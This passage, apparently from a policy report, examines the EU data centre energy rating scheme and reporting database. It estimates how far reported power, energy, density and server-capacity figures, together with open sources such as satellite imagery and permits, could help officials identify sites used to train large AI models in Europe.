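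Data centres below 500 kW may also join the labelling scheme. Their labels could help a hospital or town council choose a hosting company, but they have little relevance to AI training.

### Objections from the industry

Operators most often complain that a single scale for the whole EU ignores differences in climate and water supply. Peters (2026) made this criticism on the day of adoption in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, written for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies. A data centre in Seville needs more cooling than one in Luleå, so it will tend to get a worse grade with the same equipment.

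The Commission answers that the scheme is mainly for comparing data centres in the same region. The label shows cooling degree days, and a document common to all labels must explain how climate, size and age affect the grades. It must also explain the trade-off between PUE and WUE. Evaporating water is an efficient way to cool a building, so an operator can often improve its PUE by accepting a worse WUE.

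This answer is reasonable for a customer choosing between two data centres near Madrid, but weaker for an investment fund that ranks sites across Europe by the letters on their labels and may never open the explanatory document.

Microsoft objected to the water classes in particular. In a July filing in Germany's lobbying register, reported by CircleID, it proposed a scale with the best grade below 0.3 and the worst above 2.0. The Commission kept A at 0.1 or below and G above 1.0. A site could get the top grade on Microsoft's scale while using nearly three times as much water per unit of computing energy as the Commission allows for an A. The average in the first-round figures was near the middle of the Commission's scale, so the case for doubling its range looks weak.

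These limits may soon affect more than reputation. The consultation on minimum performance standards, open until 14 December 2026, proposes a PUE below 1.5 for existing data centres by 2030 and a WUE of at most 0.4, according to Mereu. If the classes stay as they are, existing sites in PUE class E or WUE class D would fail these standards. The invented site would narrowly meet the water standard with the meter in its old position but fail it with the meter in the new one.

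*Beware unintended consequences* (Alsop, 2026) reported in May that the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, a group of more than 120 operators and associations, supported the idea of a rating but felt that the Commission had not listened on key points.

In *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), the Uptime Institute judged the simplified label broadly acceptable to operators but criticised it for ignoring the efficiency of the IT equipment. The Commission's consultants had proposed a fuller label, but according to the institute it would have required up to 20 indicators that the database doesn't collect. The Commission preferred to use data that operators already report, to avoid creating extra work for them.

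That choice also has a drawback for anyone interested in AI. Better indicators of IT performance would probably have required operators to disclose more about their machines, and some of that information might have distinguished a hall of GPUs from a hall of ordinary servers.

### Objections from campaigners and politicians

Critics of the renewable energy figures point to guarantees of origin. Mereu, following a report in EUobserver, explains that a data centre that runs on coal or gas power at night can buy enough of these certificates over the year to appear fully renewable. The July draft made this easier by dropping time-matching from the basic indicator.

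The two letter grades depend only on PUE and WUE, so Mereu goes too far in suggesting that certificates could secure a high rating. Certificates can, however, raise the renewable percentage printed next to the grades. The March format at least shows how much of that percentage comes from certificates, which is more than two-thirds in the invented example.

Supporters of nuclear power also put pressure on the Commission. Delépine reports that Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, wrote to it on 12 May asking it to include nuclear energy and hydropower. EU law already classed hydropower as renewable, but the March draft's ten-year age limit for plants would have ruled out certificates from most of Europe's dams. The July draft relaxed that limit for the basic indicator and added nuclear power.

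Lighthouse Reports objected in its legal complaint that the label shows ratios instead of consumption. This objection is harder for the Commission to answer. If the 500 MW data centre cut its WUE to 0.05, it would get an A for water while using 153,300 cubic metres a year, about three times as much as the 20 MW site that gets a C. People who share a river with a data centre care about the total volume of water it uses. The Commission has that figure for each site that reports it, but the amended clause would keep it secret.

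## What the reported figures can reveal about AI training

Under the amended clause, officials will still see a site's water volume, but the public will not. A Commission official with the full confidential record can also see each site's installed power, energy use, computer room area and server capacity. The official can use these figures to estimate the most AI training a site could have done in a year, and so rule out many of the smaller sites. It is much harder to show that a particular site did train a model, because other kinds of computing can produce the same figures.

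### Load factor and density

The database calculates neither of the two most useful ratios, but an official could work them out from fields that operators already fill in:

load factor = IT energy ÷ (installed IT power × 8,760 hours)

density = installed IT power ÷ computer room floor area

The invented 20 MW site has a load factor of 122,640 MWh ÷ (20 MW × 8,760 h) = 0.70 and a power density of 20,000 kW ÷ 4,000 m² = 5 kW per square metre.

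Both ratios should be high at an AI training site. Accelerators are expensive and lose value quickly, so their owners want to run them day and night. They also draw far more power than ordinary servers in the same space. If a rack takes up 3 m², including its share of the aisles, an ordinary rack drawing 8 kW has a density of 2.7 kW per square metre. A rack of four servers, each with eight H100 chips at 1.4 kW per chip, draws 45 kW, for a density of 15 kW per square metre. Some newer racks hold 72 accelerators and draw over 100 kW, for a density of more than 30 kW per square metre.

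In 2023, most reporting sites were far from such values. The consultants' report for the Commission, *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, gives medians of 1,287 kW of installed IT power, 1,593 m² of computer rooms and 5.4 GWh of IT energy. A site at all three medians would have a load factor of 0.48 and a density of 0.8 kW per square metre. The German averages give a load factor of 0.41 and a density of 1.1 kW per square metre. The consultants' chart of densities at 748 sites stops at about 13.5 kW per square metre, which suggests that few if any sites reported the density of a hall packed with H100s.

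The invented site has about six times the density of the median values. A modern cloud hall with 15 kW racks would have the same density, so this figure doesn't establish that the site is used for AI. An official also couldn't learn from the database what is normal for AI sites, because the form has no category for them. The official would need figures from operators of known AI sites, calculated with the same definitions.

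The definitions matter because a machine usually draws less power than its nominal demand. If a training cluster ran 90% of the time and drew 80% of its nominal demand while running, its load factor would be 0.72. A threshold of 0.9, which might seem reasonable for machines that run almost constantly, would miss the cluster.

Load factor is also easy to confuse with computing utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a program achieves. A training run may reach only 40% of peak because the chips spend much of their time moving data, which also draws a lot of power. A load factor of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that a site did 70% of the computing it could have done.

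### Errors in the two ratios

Load factor was the least reliable measure the consultants tested, with plausible values for only 68.7% of sites, compared with 88.4% for density. Many of the implausible load factors implied fewer than 50 hours at full power or more than the 8,760 hours in a year, and most of the implausible densities were zero or close to it. An official searching for unusually busy, dense sites would therefore also find many data-entry errors.

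Some correct entries are misleading too, because an operator may report rated IT power instead of installed IT power. For example, a hall built for 20 MW might have 1,600 m² of computer rooms and 8 MW of servers, which draw 7.2 MW on average. Its load factor is 0.90 and its density is 5 kW/m² if calculated from installed power, but the load factor falls to 0.36 and the density rises to 12.5 kW/m² if calculated from rated power. A busy, fairly ordinary hall would then look dense and mostly idle. The official can at least see which figure the operator used.

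Density is least reliable while a site is growing. The European Commission's 2024 Regulation requires a weighted average when power changes during the year, but sets no such rule for floor area. If an operator opens a second hall in December, it might divide the year's average power by the area of both halls.

AI developers don't always pack their machines tightly, either. An older hall may be able to cool only one eight-chip server per rack. Each rack would then draw 11.2 kW, or 3.7 kW per square metre over the same 3 m², which is less than the figure for the invented site.

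Waste heat temperature and redundancy are weaker clues. Many dense AI clusters use liquid cooling, which can remove heat at higher temperatures than air cooling. The median waste heat temperature in the first round was 23 °C, so an entry of 45 °C would suggest liquid cooling, but it would not show what the machines were computing. A training site may also need less backup power than a bank's data centre, because a training run can restart from a saved copy after a failure. The form records redundancy, but an operator that trains models may still want full backup power for its other customers.

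### Why the server capacity field leaves out accelerators

Server capacity is the only field meant to measure how much computing the machines can do. The operator adds up its servers' scores on a benchmark called SERT. Manufacturers declare SERT results under the ecodesign rules, which set environmental requirements for products sold in the EU. The consultants suspected that the field could not capture servers built around GPUs, and the reason is in the ecodesign rules.

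The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/424* (2019). They define a server's processor as its central processing unit, or CPU. GPUs and similar chips come under a separate term, "auxiliary processing accelerator". The benchmark runs eleven small test programs called worklets, of which seven test the CPU, two the memory and two the storage. The regulation combines the results into an efficiency score:

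efficiency = exp(0.65 × ln CPU + 0.30 × ln memory + 0.05 × ln storage)

Here "CPU", "memory" and "storage" stand for the server's efficiency on each group of worklets. The formula is a weighted geometric mean that gives the CPU a weight of 65% and has no term for accelerators. The database uses the performance score instead of the efficiency score, but both come from the same test.

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions to Commission Regulation (EU) No 2019/424* (2020) lists the seven CPU worklets, which include compressing, encrypting and sorting data. The geometric mean of their scores is 4.35 for a typical server with two CPUs. Two of the worklets, LU and SOR, are the kind of numerical calculation that GPUs do well, but this test uses them to measure the CPU.

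The ecodesign rules require testers to remove accelerators on plug-in cards before measuring a server's idle power, efficiency or performance. A server with eight GPU cards therefore has the same declared performance as an identical server with eight empty slots. Accelerators built into the motherboard or the CPU package can stay in place, but no worklet measures what they add. Many AI servers carry their GPUs on a separate board, which does not clearly fit either description, but those GPUs do not count towards the score in either case.

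The regulation does not exclude AI servers as a class. It excludes servers with more than four processor sockets, but only CPUs count as processors, so a machine with two CPUs and eight GPUs is a two-socket server. Its definition of "high performance computing" servers explicitly covers deep learning. These servers are exempt from the minimum standards for idle power and efficiency, but not from the duty to declare performance. According to the European Commission, that duty is the same for all servers in scope, except that machines custom-made as one-offs are exempt from the publication duty.

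The database therefore does not record a GPU cluster's AI capacity, even if the operator fills in the server field correctly. The regulation required the Commission to review the rules by March 2022, but the topics it listed for that review did not include measuring accelerators.

### A clue in the missing capacity

The server capacity field leaves out GPUs, and this omission could help an official identify halls that use them heavily. Suppose an ordinary server has a nominal demand of 0.8 kW and an eight-GPU server, with its share of the network, 11.2 kW. If both have the same CPUs and memory, they get about the same score. A 20 MW hall could hold 25,000 ordinary servers but only 1,786 GPU servers, so the GPU hall would report about a fourteenth of the server capacity for the same installed power.

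An official could divide server capacity by installed IT power for every site and look for unusually low ratios. This would need no new fields. It is probably a better test for accelerators than density, because it doesn't depend on how closely the operator packs the racks. Nobody has published such a test, and the consultants never checked the quality of the server capacity data.

Some ordinary sites would also have low results. Disks and network equipment add to installed power but not to server capacity, so a storage site would look a little like a GPU hall until the official checked its storage field. Operators have to count only servers installed since the 2024 Regulation came into force in June 2024, so a hall of older machines could also report very little capacity. But operators must state what share of the floor their figure covers, so the official could set aside sites with a low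 share.

The ecodesign rules require manufacturers to declare each server's product type, and the possible types include high performance computing servers and servers with integrated accelerators. This is a more direct clue to AI training than the reported figures, but it never reaches the database because data centre operators don't have to report it.

### The power and energy behind a training run

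To use the power and energy fields, an official needs to know how much electricity a training run takes. The calculation has two steps:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

energy = chip-hours × power per chip

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s (989 trillion operations per second) for the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilisation it manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the speed assumed in earlier examples. Let each chip account for 1.4 kW, which is slightly more than the 1.25 kW used earlier because it includes a share of the network and storage equipment. For the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP:

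10²⁵ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) = 7.0 million chip-hours

7.0 million × 1.4 kW = 9.8 GWh

The developer would need about 3,250 chips and 4.55 MW to finish in 90 days, but only 800 chips and 1.1 MW to finish in a year.

Newer chips do more computation per unit of electricity. The B200, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, has a peak speed of about 2,250 TFLOP/s for the same kind of arithmetic. The table's assumptions are 2 kW for each B200 and its share of the other equipment, and again 40% utilisation.

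| | H100, 10²⁵ FLOP | H100, 10²⁶ FLOP | B200, 10²⁵ FLOP | B200, 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 7.0 million | 70 million | 3.1 million | 31 million |
| IT energy | 9.8 GWh | 98 GWh | 6.2 GWh | 62 GWh |
| Chips for a 90-day run | 3,250 | 32,500 | 1,430 | 14,300 |
| IT power for a 90-day run | 4.55 MW | 45.5 MW | 2.9 MW | 28.6 MW |
| IT power for a one-year run | 1.1 MW | 11.2 MW | 0.7 MW | 7.0 MW |

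These estimates are rough. The H100 run at 10²⁵ FLOP would take 13.1 GWh at 30% utilisation and 7.9 GWh at 50%. The estimates also cover only the run itself. Experiments, failed runs and idle chips add to the energy that a site reports, and cooling adds more to its total. With a PUE of 1.2, the 9.8 GWh would appear as 11.8 GWh of total energy.

### What this means for the 500 kW threshold

At 1.4 kW per chip, a site just below the reporting threshold would take 2.2 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with the earlier estimate of about two years. With 250 B200s, it would take about 17 months. Few developers would wait that long for a model that competitors could overtake in the meantime, so the threshold covers any single site training such a model at a normal pace. It clearly covers a single site training a 10²⁶ FLOP model at that pace, because even with B200s a 90-day run needs 57 times the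 threshold power.

However, the margin at 10²⁵ operations is shrinking. A site below 500 kW can use at most 4.38 GWh a year for computing, while B200s need 6.2 GWh for a run of this size. A chip that did 41% more work per unit of energy could complete the run within that limit. Developers can also do part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the B200 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If almost the whole run used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation and power, 250 B200s could finish it in eight and a half months.

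This is not a strong reason to lower the reporting threshold. As chips improve, the AI Act's 10²⁵ figure will correspond to less and less advanced models. A lower reporting threshold would also add many small server rooms to the database, and a developer could still avoid reporting by using more sites.

### Ruling sites out by their energy use

The conversion is most useful in reverse, to set an upper limit on the training a site could have done. An official who knows the site's IT energy can calculate this limit by assuming that all of it went into training on efficient chips.

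Among sites with usable IT energy figures in the first round, the median was 5.4 GWh, enough for at most about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with H100s. At least half of these sites therefore could not have completed a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 2023 at the assumed efficiency, even if they had done nothing else all year. With B200s, the limit for the same energy is 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so an official would have to raise the limit as better chips came into use.

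Installed power also narrows the list. A 90-day run at 10²⁵ FLOP needs several megawatts. In the first round, 217 reporting sites had between 2 and 10 MW of installed IT power and 55 had more, which leaves 272 candidates out of 770. For a 90-day run at 10²⁶ FLOP, only some of the 55 sites above 10 MW would qualify, few enough for an official to look into each one. Sites that gave no installed power would need a separate check, since leaving the field blank shouldn't remove a site from the list.

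This test doesn't show that any remaining site trained a model. The invented site used 122.6 GWh for computing, enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with H100s or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with B200s, but if it belonged to a bank, it might have used none of that energy for AI training.

In its response to the consultants' second report, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) opposed publishing total energy use, arguing that competitors could deduce a site's computing capacity and customer base from it. A competitor that already knew a site was full of H100s could estimate its capacity fairly well, but an official who didn't know what machines were inside could work out only an upper limit.

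### Other computing that looks like training

Inference is the hardest activity to tell apart from training, because it can use the same chips in the same building. Demand from users rises and falls over the day, but a yearly total doesn't show that pattern. An inference cluster that runs at 90% of its nominal power for twelve hours a day and 50% for the other twelve has a load factor of 0.70, about the same as a training cluster that runs at 93% for nine months of the year and is switched off for three.

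The data traffic fields would do little to distinguish AI training from text inference, because both can involve light traffic. A collection of 60 terabytes of text, enough to train a large language model, is 0.00006 exabytes in the unit that the form uses, and text answers to users also take up little space. Heavy outgoing traffic would suggest that a site streams video or serves files. The European Commission's March draft deletes these fields, which would make video sites harder to exclude but would make little difference to separating training from inference.

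Scientific computing centres, like AI training sites, use large numbers of accelerators at high density and keep them busy. The legal definition of a high performance computing server covers both uses. The operator's name is often a better way to tell them apart than any ratio, since a weather service is unlikely to be training large language models. But a university supercomputer may do both, and its record has no field for how much time each takes.

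Cryptocurrency mining can produce a load factor close to 1, because miners earn money for every hour that their machines run. Most large operations use chips built for one calculation, which cannot train AI models. Some may not have to report, because installed IT power counts network, server and storage equipment, and a miner might argue that its machines are none of these. A mine that did report would have almost no server capacity for its power, so the capacity test that finds GPU halls would flag it as an extreme case. To tell it from an AI site, an official would again have to rely on the name or ask the operator.

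When few sites train large models, most of the sites a test flags can be false alarms, even if the test is fairly accurate. Suppose 10 of the 272 sites above 2 MW train large models, and a combined test correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 9 training sites and 26 others, so only about one flag in four would be right. These error rates are invented, and no one has measured the real ones. The list of 35 sites would still give an investigator a useful start, but it would be a poor basis for accusing an operator.

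### Training that the figures miss

A developer could divide a training run between sites. A 90-day run at 10²⁵ FLOP would need 3,250 H100s, which would fit into ten sites of about 455 kW each, all below the reporting threshold. Exchanging results over long distances is much slower than within one building, which makes this method less attractive, but developers can reduce the exchanges by having each site work alone for longer. If the sites were above the threshold, each would report ordinary power and energy figures, and only the operator's name might connect their records.

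A simpler way to hide a cluster is to rent space in a large colocation data centre. Suppose a 40 MW building has 16,000 m² of computer rooms. One tenant has 5 MW of accelerators in 400 m², running at a load factor of 0.90. The other tenants have 35 MW in the remaining space, running at 0.50.

| | AI tenant | Other tenants | Whole building, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed IT power | 5 MW | 35 MW | 40 MW |
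| Load factor | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Density (kW/m²) | 12.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

With H100s, the tenant could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about 82 days, and the building's reported figures would still look like those of any busy colocation site. Its server capacity per kilowatt would be only about an eighth lower than without the accelerators, too small a difference to notice when operators can extrapolate from partial data.

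This is a serious weakness because colocation sites made up 54% of those that reported in the first round. The ratios work best when a company fills a whole building with its own accelerators, but in that case the operator's name is often reason enough to ask whether the site is used for AI training.

### What a yearly figure can't show

A new site's first-year figures are easy to misread. The first report for a 20 MW site that opens on 1 October covers only 92 days. If the site runs at a load factor of 0.70, it uses 30,912 MWh by the end of the year. Calculating the load factor over the usual 8,760 hours gives 0.18, which wrongly suggests a nearly empty building. The official has to use the 2,208 hours in the reported period instead. Even then, the first months may include a lot of testing and installation, so a low result isn't evidence against later training.

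The energy test can also miss a training run that spans two calendar years. If a developer trains a 10²⁵ FLOP model on H100s between 1 November and 29 January, the run uses about 6.7 GWh in the first year and 3.2 GWh in the second. Each figure is below what the whole run requires, so an official who checked each year separately could wrongly rule out the site. The test should therefore use the total for two consecutive years.

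The training may be long over before the official can run any test. A 90-day run that starts on 1 January finishes by the end of March, more than thirteen months before the report for that year is due. If a provider had failed to notify the AI Office of its model, the database could at best support an investigation after the training had ended.

More frequent power readings would reveal much more. Hourly data would show inference as a daily rise and fall in power use, and a long training run as weeks of steady use with sudden drops when it stops. Readings taken at least once a second could also show regular swings in power, because thousands of chips in a training run tend to calculate together and then exchange results together. None of these patterns is conclusive, because cryptocurrency mining also uses steady power, many scientific programs also alternate between calculating and exchanging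 results, and a site that mixes training with inference produces a mixture of both patterns.

Operators may soon have some of this information. Under the July draft, as Linklaters describe it, they would measure IT energy at the racks, where a 45 kW rack of accelerators is easy to tell from an 8 kW rack of ordinary servers. But they would report only the yearly total to the database. The ten-year record-keeping duty doesn't mention individual readings, so an operator might have deleted them by the time an official asked for them.

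An operator that expected its power data to be examined could also disguise its activity. Batteries can smooth out short swings, and software can give the chips pointless calculations during pauses to keep their power use level. Both methods cost money, but some operators may use them anyway to protect their equipment and the grid, so a smooth power curve wouldn't prove that an operator was hiding something.

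## Known AI sites in Europe: what open sources show

Officials looking for AI training sites can also use open sources, so the database is useful for this only if it adds to them. Researchers outside government have used satellite images, permits, grid records and company announcements to find many of the world's largest AI data centres. For some of these sites, they also know how many chips are inside and which company uses them, and the database has no field for either.

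### Finding a site

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has the most detailed public collection of data on AI data centres. The collection started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later it covered 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power.

The search usually starts with text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of a New York Times report that mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi. The researchers looked through satellite images of Madison County until they saw a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it because they had already identified an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

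Three features distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse in satellite images: cooling units with fans, around the building or on the roof; a row of backup generators along the side; and an electrical substation nearby. Free images from the EU's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 metres. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch AI's data, found this good enough to show halls, substations and cleared ground. The images can't show a cooling fan 5.5 metres across, because it is smaller than one pixel. To see the fans, researchers buy commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better.

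Permits give some details that the images don't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so American operators normally need an air quality permit. The application may list the number and size of the generators, the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. Grid operators also sometimes announce large new connections. But a permit or connection shows what a company plans, and the company may take years to build that much or may never do so.

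The amount of this paperwork available online varies by country and local authority. The *Swedish data center tracker*, which a researcher is compiling to estimate how data centres affect electricity prices, draws on news reports and press releases. Some of the best data may also be private. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis sells access to its own satellite-based model.

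### Turning fans and generators into megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates the size of the computing load. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a unit's capacity from its type, floor area and fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

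total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE compares the two power capacities, whereas the database's PUE compares energy use over a year. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow through the towers, as stated in a permit, converts to about 212 MW. The cooling overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2, so the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW.

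Electrical equipment can also indicate a site's power capacity. Suppose a permit lists 50 backup generators of 2.4 MW each. If they can power the whole site, total facility power is up to 120 MW, which allows up to 100 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 86 MW at 1.4. But some operators leave part of their AI hardware without backup, which Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest sites, so an estimate based on generators alone can be too low.

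The most reliable method starts from a disclosed chip count. Epoch AI multiplies that count by the server power per chip and adds 14% for other IT equipment.

About 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 MW would usually have a true value between 71 and 140 MW. When tested against other evidence, the cooling model gave 77% to 118% of the reference value, but Epoch AI had tuned it partly on the same data, so errors may be larger at new sites. Mistaking the type of equipment can make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI once took the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for the building.

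Computing capacity is harder to estimate than power because satellite images don't show the chips. If no company has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying in the previous quarter. On 6 November 2026, it cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from the equivalent of 97,000 H100 chips to 53,000 because it had changed its view of which chips were inside, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

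### Coverage of Europe

Epoch AI estimates that its collection covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, and its overview gives no separate total for the EU. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site usually needs about 100 MW of IT power once complete to be included, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. A European cluster of 10 or 20 MW could easily be missing, even though it could train a model above the AI Act's threshold.

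News reports and company statements cover more European sites, but in less depth. AI cloud companies want customers and investors to know how big they are. Nebius, for instance, plans a $10 billion site of up to 310 MW in Lappeenranta, Finland (Pattanaik, 2026, *Nebius to build 310MW AI factory in Finland’s Lappeenranta*). At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, a 310 MW site would cost $9.3 billion, which is close to the announced cost.

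Chip counts in announcements are less dependable. Nebius said that expanding its Mäntsälä site, also in Finland, to 75 MW would make room for up to 60,000 GPUs, or 1.25 kW per GPU. Newer chips can need twice as much power, which would leave room for fewer than 30,000, though they would still do more computing in total.

For some sites, the only public figure is the cost. The European technology policy think tank interface mentions a €1.2 billion AI cluster in Sweden by the French AI developer Mistral. At the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power in Epoch AI's cost model, the cluster would have between 30 and 40 MW of IT power, provided that the €1.2 billion covers the building as well as the chips.

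### Five European sites

**Sines, Portugal.** The Start Campus site is one of the best-documented AI data centres in the EU. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) puts its IT power at 33 MW and its computing capacity at about 32,000 H100 equivalents. The cloud company Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them. Epoch AI projects 233 MW by September 2027, when a second building should open. The developer plans six buildings totalling 1.2 GW by 2030.

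The entry refers to 12,600 "GB300 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, so 12,600 racks would hold 907,200 chips, with an impossible 36 watts for each. If the site instead has 12,600 chips, each has 2.6 kW, which is plausible, and Epoch AI's computing estimate also matches that number of chips. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the site could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about nine days. The images and announcements don't show whether Microsoft trains models there or only runs them for customers.

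**Hamina, Finland.** Google owns and runs this campus. Fortune (2026) describes it as a former paper mill that uses seawater for cooling. Its power and chips are much less certain than those at Sines, and the cooling model may not help, because a building cooled by seawater needs fewer large fans outside. Google has also agreed to buy up to half the energy from a nuclear plant at Loviisa for 22 years, but the contract can supply several sites, so it doesn't show how much any one of them uses.

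Large cloud companies can be vaguer about size than their smaller rivals. Converge Digest's list of Finnish projects gives 310 MW for Nebius's site in Lappeenranta and an initial 50 MW for TikTok's in Lahti. For Microsoft, it names three municipalities and gives about 250,000 as the number of residents who could get heat from its data centres, but it gives no figure in megawatts.

**Bruyères-le-Châtel, France.** This site south of Paris serves Mistral. A March 2025 press release, carried by AIwire as *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deploy High-Density AI Supercomputer in France*, names Eclairion for the data centre, the cloud company Fluidstack for the cluster, and Mistral as the cluster's user. Data Center Map's *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel* adds the street address, the area of four hectares and a rack capacity of 30 to 200 kW, compared with 8 kW for an ordinary rack.

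By mid-2026, NVIDIA reported that Mistral had 18,000 "GB200 systems" running and was building a 44 MW data centre in the same commune. A GB200 contains two B200 chips, so the number could mean 18,000 or 36,000 chips. At the 2 kW per chip assumed earlier, the chips would need 36 MW or 72 MW. If they are all in the 44 MW building, only the lower count fits. At that count, they could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about a week.

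Public supercomputers are the easiest AI sites to find, because governments announce them and researchers publish what they do with them. The EU's supercomputing body named the hosts of its first seven "AI factories" in December 2024, and *EuroHPC JU selects seven hosting sites for AI factories* (Oladimeji, 2024) lists them with their towns. The public record is even more useful for Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer run by the research organisation CNRS, because NVIDIA names three language models that the company LINAGORA trained on it, the largest with 23 billion parameters.

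This is direct evidence of training, which neither a satellite image nor an energy figure can provide. It also helps to judge the scale of the training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 23 billion parameters would need about 72 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a very large amount of text for a model of that size, so LINAGORA's models are very probably well below the threshold.

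NVIDIA, Mistral, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Emirati investment company MGX plan to build Campus AI, a 1.4 GW site near Paris. Construction should start in 2026 and the site should be operating by 2028, according to Blackridge Research's market research page *Top 7 Upcoming Data Centers in France 2026*. The EU also plans "AI gigafactories" with at least 100,000 H100 equivalents each, compared with up to 25,000 for an AI factory, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?*. A separate group of eight French companies has bid to host a gigafactory.

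An AI gigafactory of the minimum size would need about 140 MW if it used actual H100s, which is about a tenth of Campus AI's planned power. Sines could pass the minimum size sooner than either French project. Epoch AI projects that it will have 472,000 H100 equivalents in September 2027.

The table compares these five sites with the database and its label. The second column contains documented information, with outside estimates marked "est." The last two columns are inferred from the 2024 Regulation and the March draft, because the public can't check whether any of the five sites has reported.

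| Site | Open sources (documented) | Database report (inferred) | Label (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines | 33 MW of IT power (est.); 12,600 chips; Nscale owns them, Microsoft uses them | Site owner and operator, local area, installed power, energy and water; neither Nscale nor Microsoft | Operator, region, "over 10 MW", PUE and WUE classes |
| Hamina | Google as operator; seawater cooling; power and chips uncertain | Google, local area, installed power, energy and water | Google, region, size category, PUE and WUE classes |
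| Bruyères-le-Châtel | Address; 44 MW building; 18,000 GB200s; Mistral as user | Probably Eclairion as operator, commune, installed power, energy and water; Mistral only if it operates the new building | Operator, Essonne, "over 10 MW", PUE and WUE classes |
| Jean Zay | Public operator; names and sizes of some models trained there | Operator, commune, installed power, energy and water; no models | Operator, region, size category, PUE and WUE classes |
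| Campus AI | 1.4 GW planned; four backers; operation by 2028 (est.) | Nothing until after opening, unless the operator reports the design | Nothing until after the first report, unless the operator reports the design |

### Where open sources are stronger

Open sources usually show changes earlier than the EU database. Epoch AI's entry for Sines shows AI chips in operation by April 2026 and land clearing for the second building the same month. Operators don't have to report on 2026 until May 2027. If all 33 MW of AI hardware started on 1 April, it would appear as about 25 MW in the yearly average. The recorded start date wouldn't reveal the change either, because the first building has been operating since October 2024, long before the AI chips arrived.

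Satellite images have a similar problem with dates. They showed a finished building in Sines about a year and a half before anyone used it for AI, and only the companies' announcements revealed when the chips arrived.

Open sources are also better for identifying the companies inside. Epoch AI records a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites and an AI user for 71, each marked as confident, likely or speculative. Some of these names are guesses, and contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret, but an investigator can still use a guess to decide which company to ask.

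Epoch AI's collection also lists a campus as a single entry. It groups nearby buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, if they share a hardware owner or facility operator. The six planned buildings at Sines have one entry in the collection but could have six records in the EU database.

### Where the database is stronger

An official could read a site's metered IT energy use for the year from the operator's report to the database, while outsiders can only estimate it within a wide range. Epoch AI says that AI data centres typically use an average of 60–80% of their power capacity. For 33 MW at Sines, that means 173–231 GWh of IT energy over a full year. If the power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range widens to 124–324 GWh. The disclosed chip count probably makes the Sines estimate more accurate than that, but outsiders still can't tell whether the chips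 are busy or idle.

The difference is similar for water. Only 15% of Epoch AI's dated site records include an estimate of water use, while every operator must report its water input to the EU database. The figure for Hamina would need careful interpretation, because seawater could make up most of it.

The database should also include buildings that don't look like AI data centres. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its own AI chips, and Epoch AI can't yet estimate their capacity with its cooling model. In the EU, the operator of such a building has to report its installed IT power even if no cooling fans are visible.

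The 217 sites between 2 and 10 MW in the first reporting round are far below Epoch AI's usual threshold, but some may be large enough for a 90-day training run at 10²⁵ FLOP. An official could at least check each site's energy use and operator. But both sources could miss a developer that rents part of a large colocation building, because the building may look ordinary both from above and in its database record.

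## Adding AI facilities to the register: data fields, legal powers and objections

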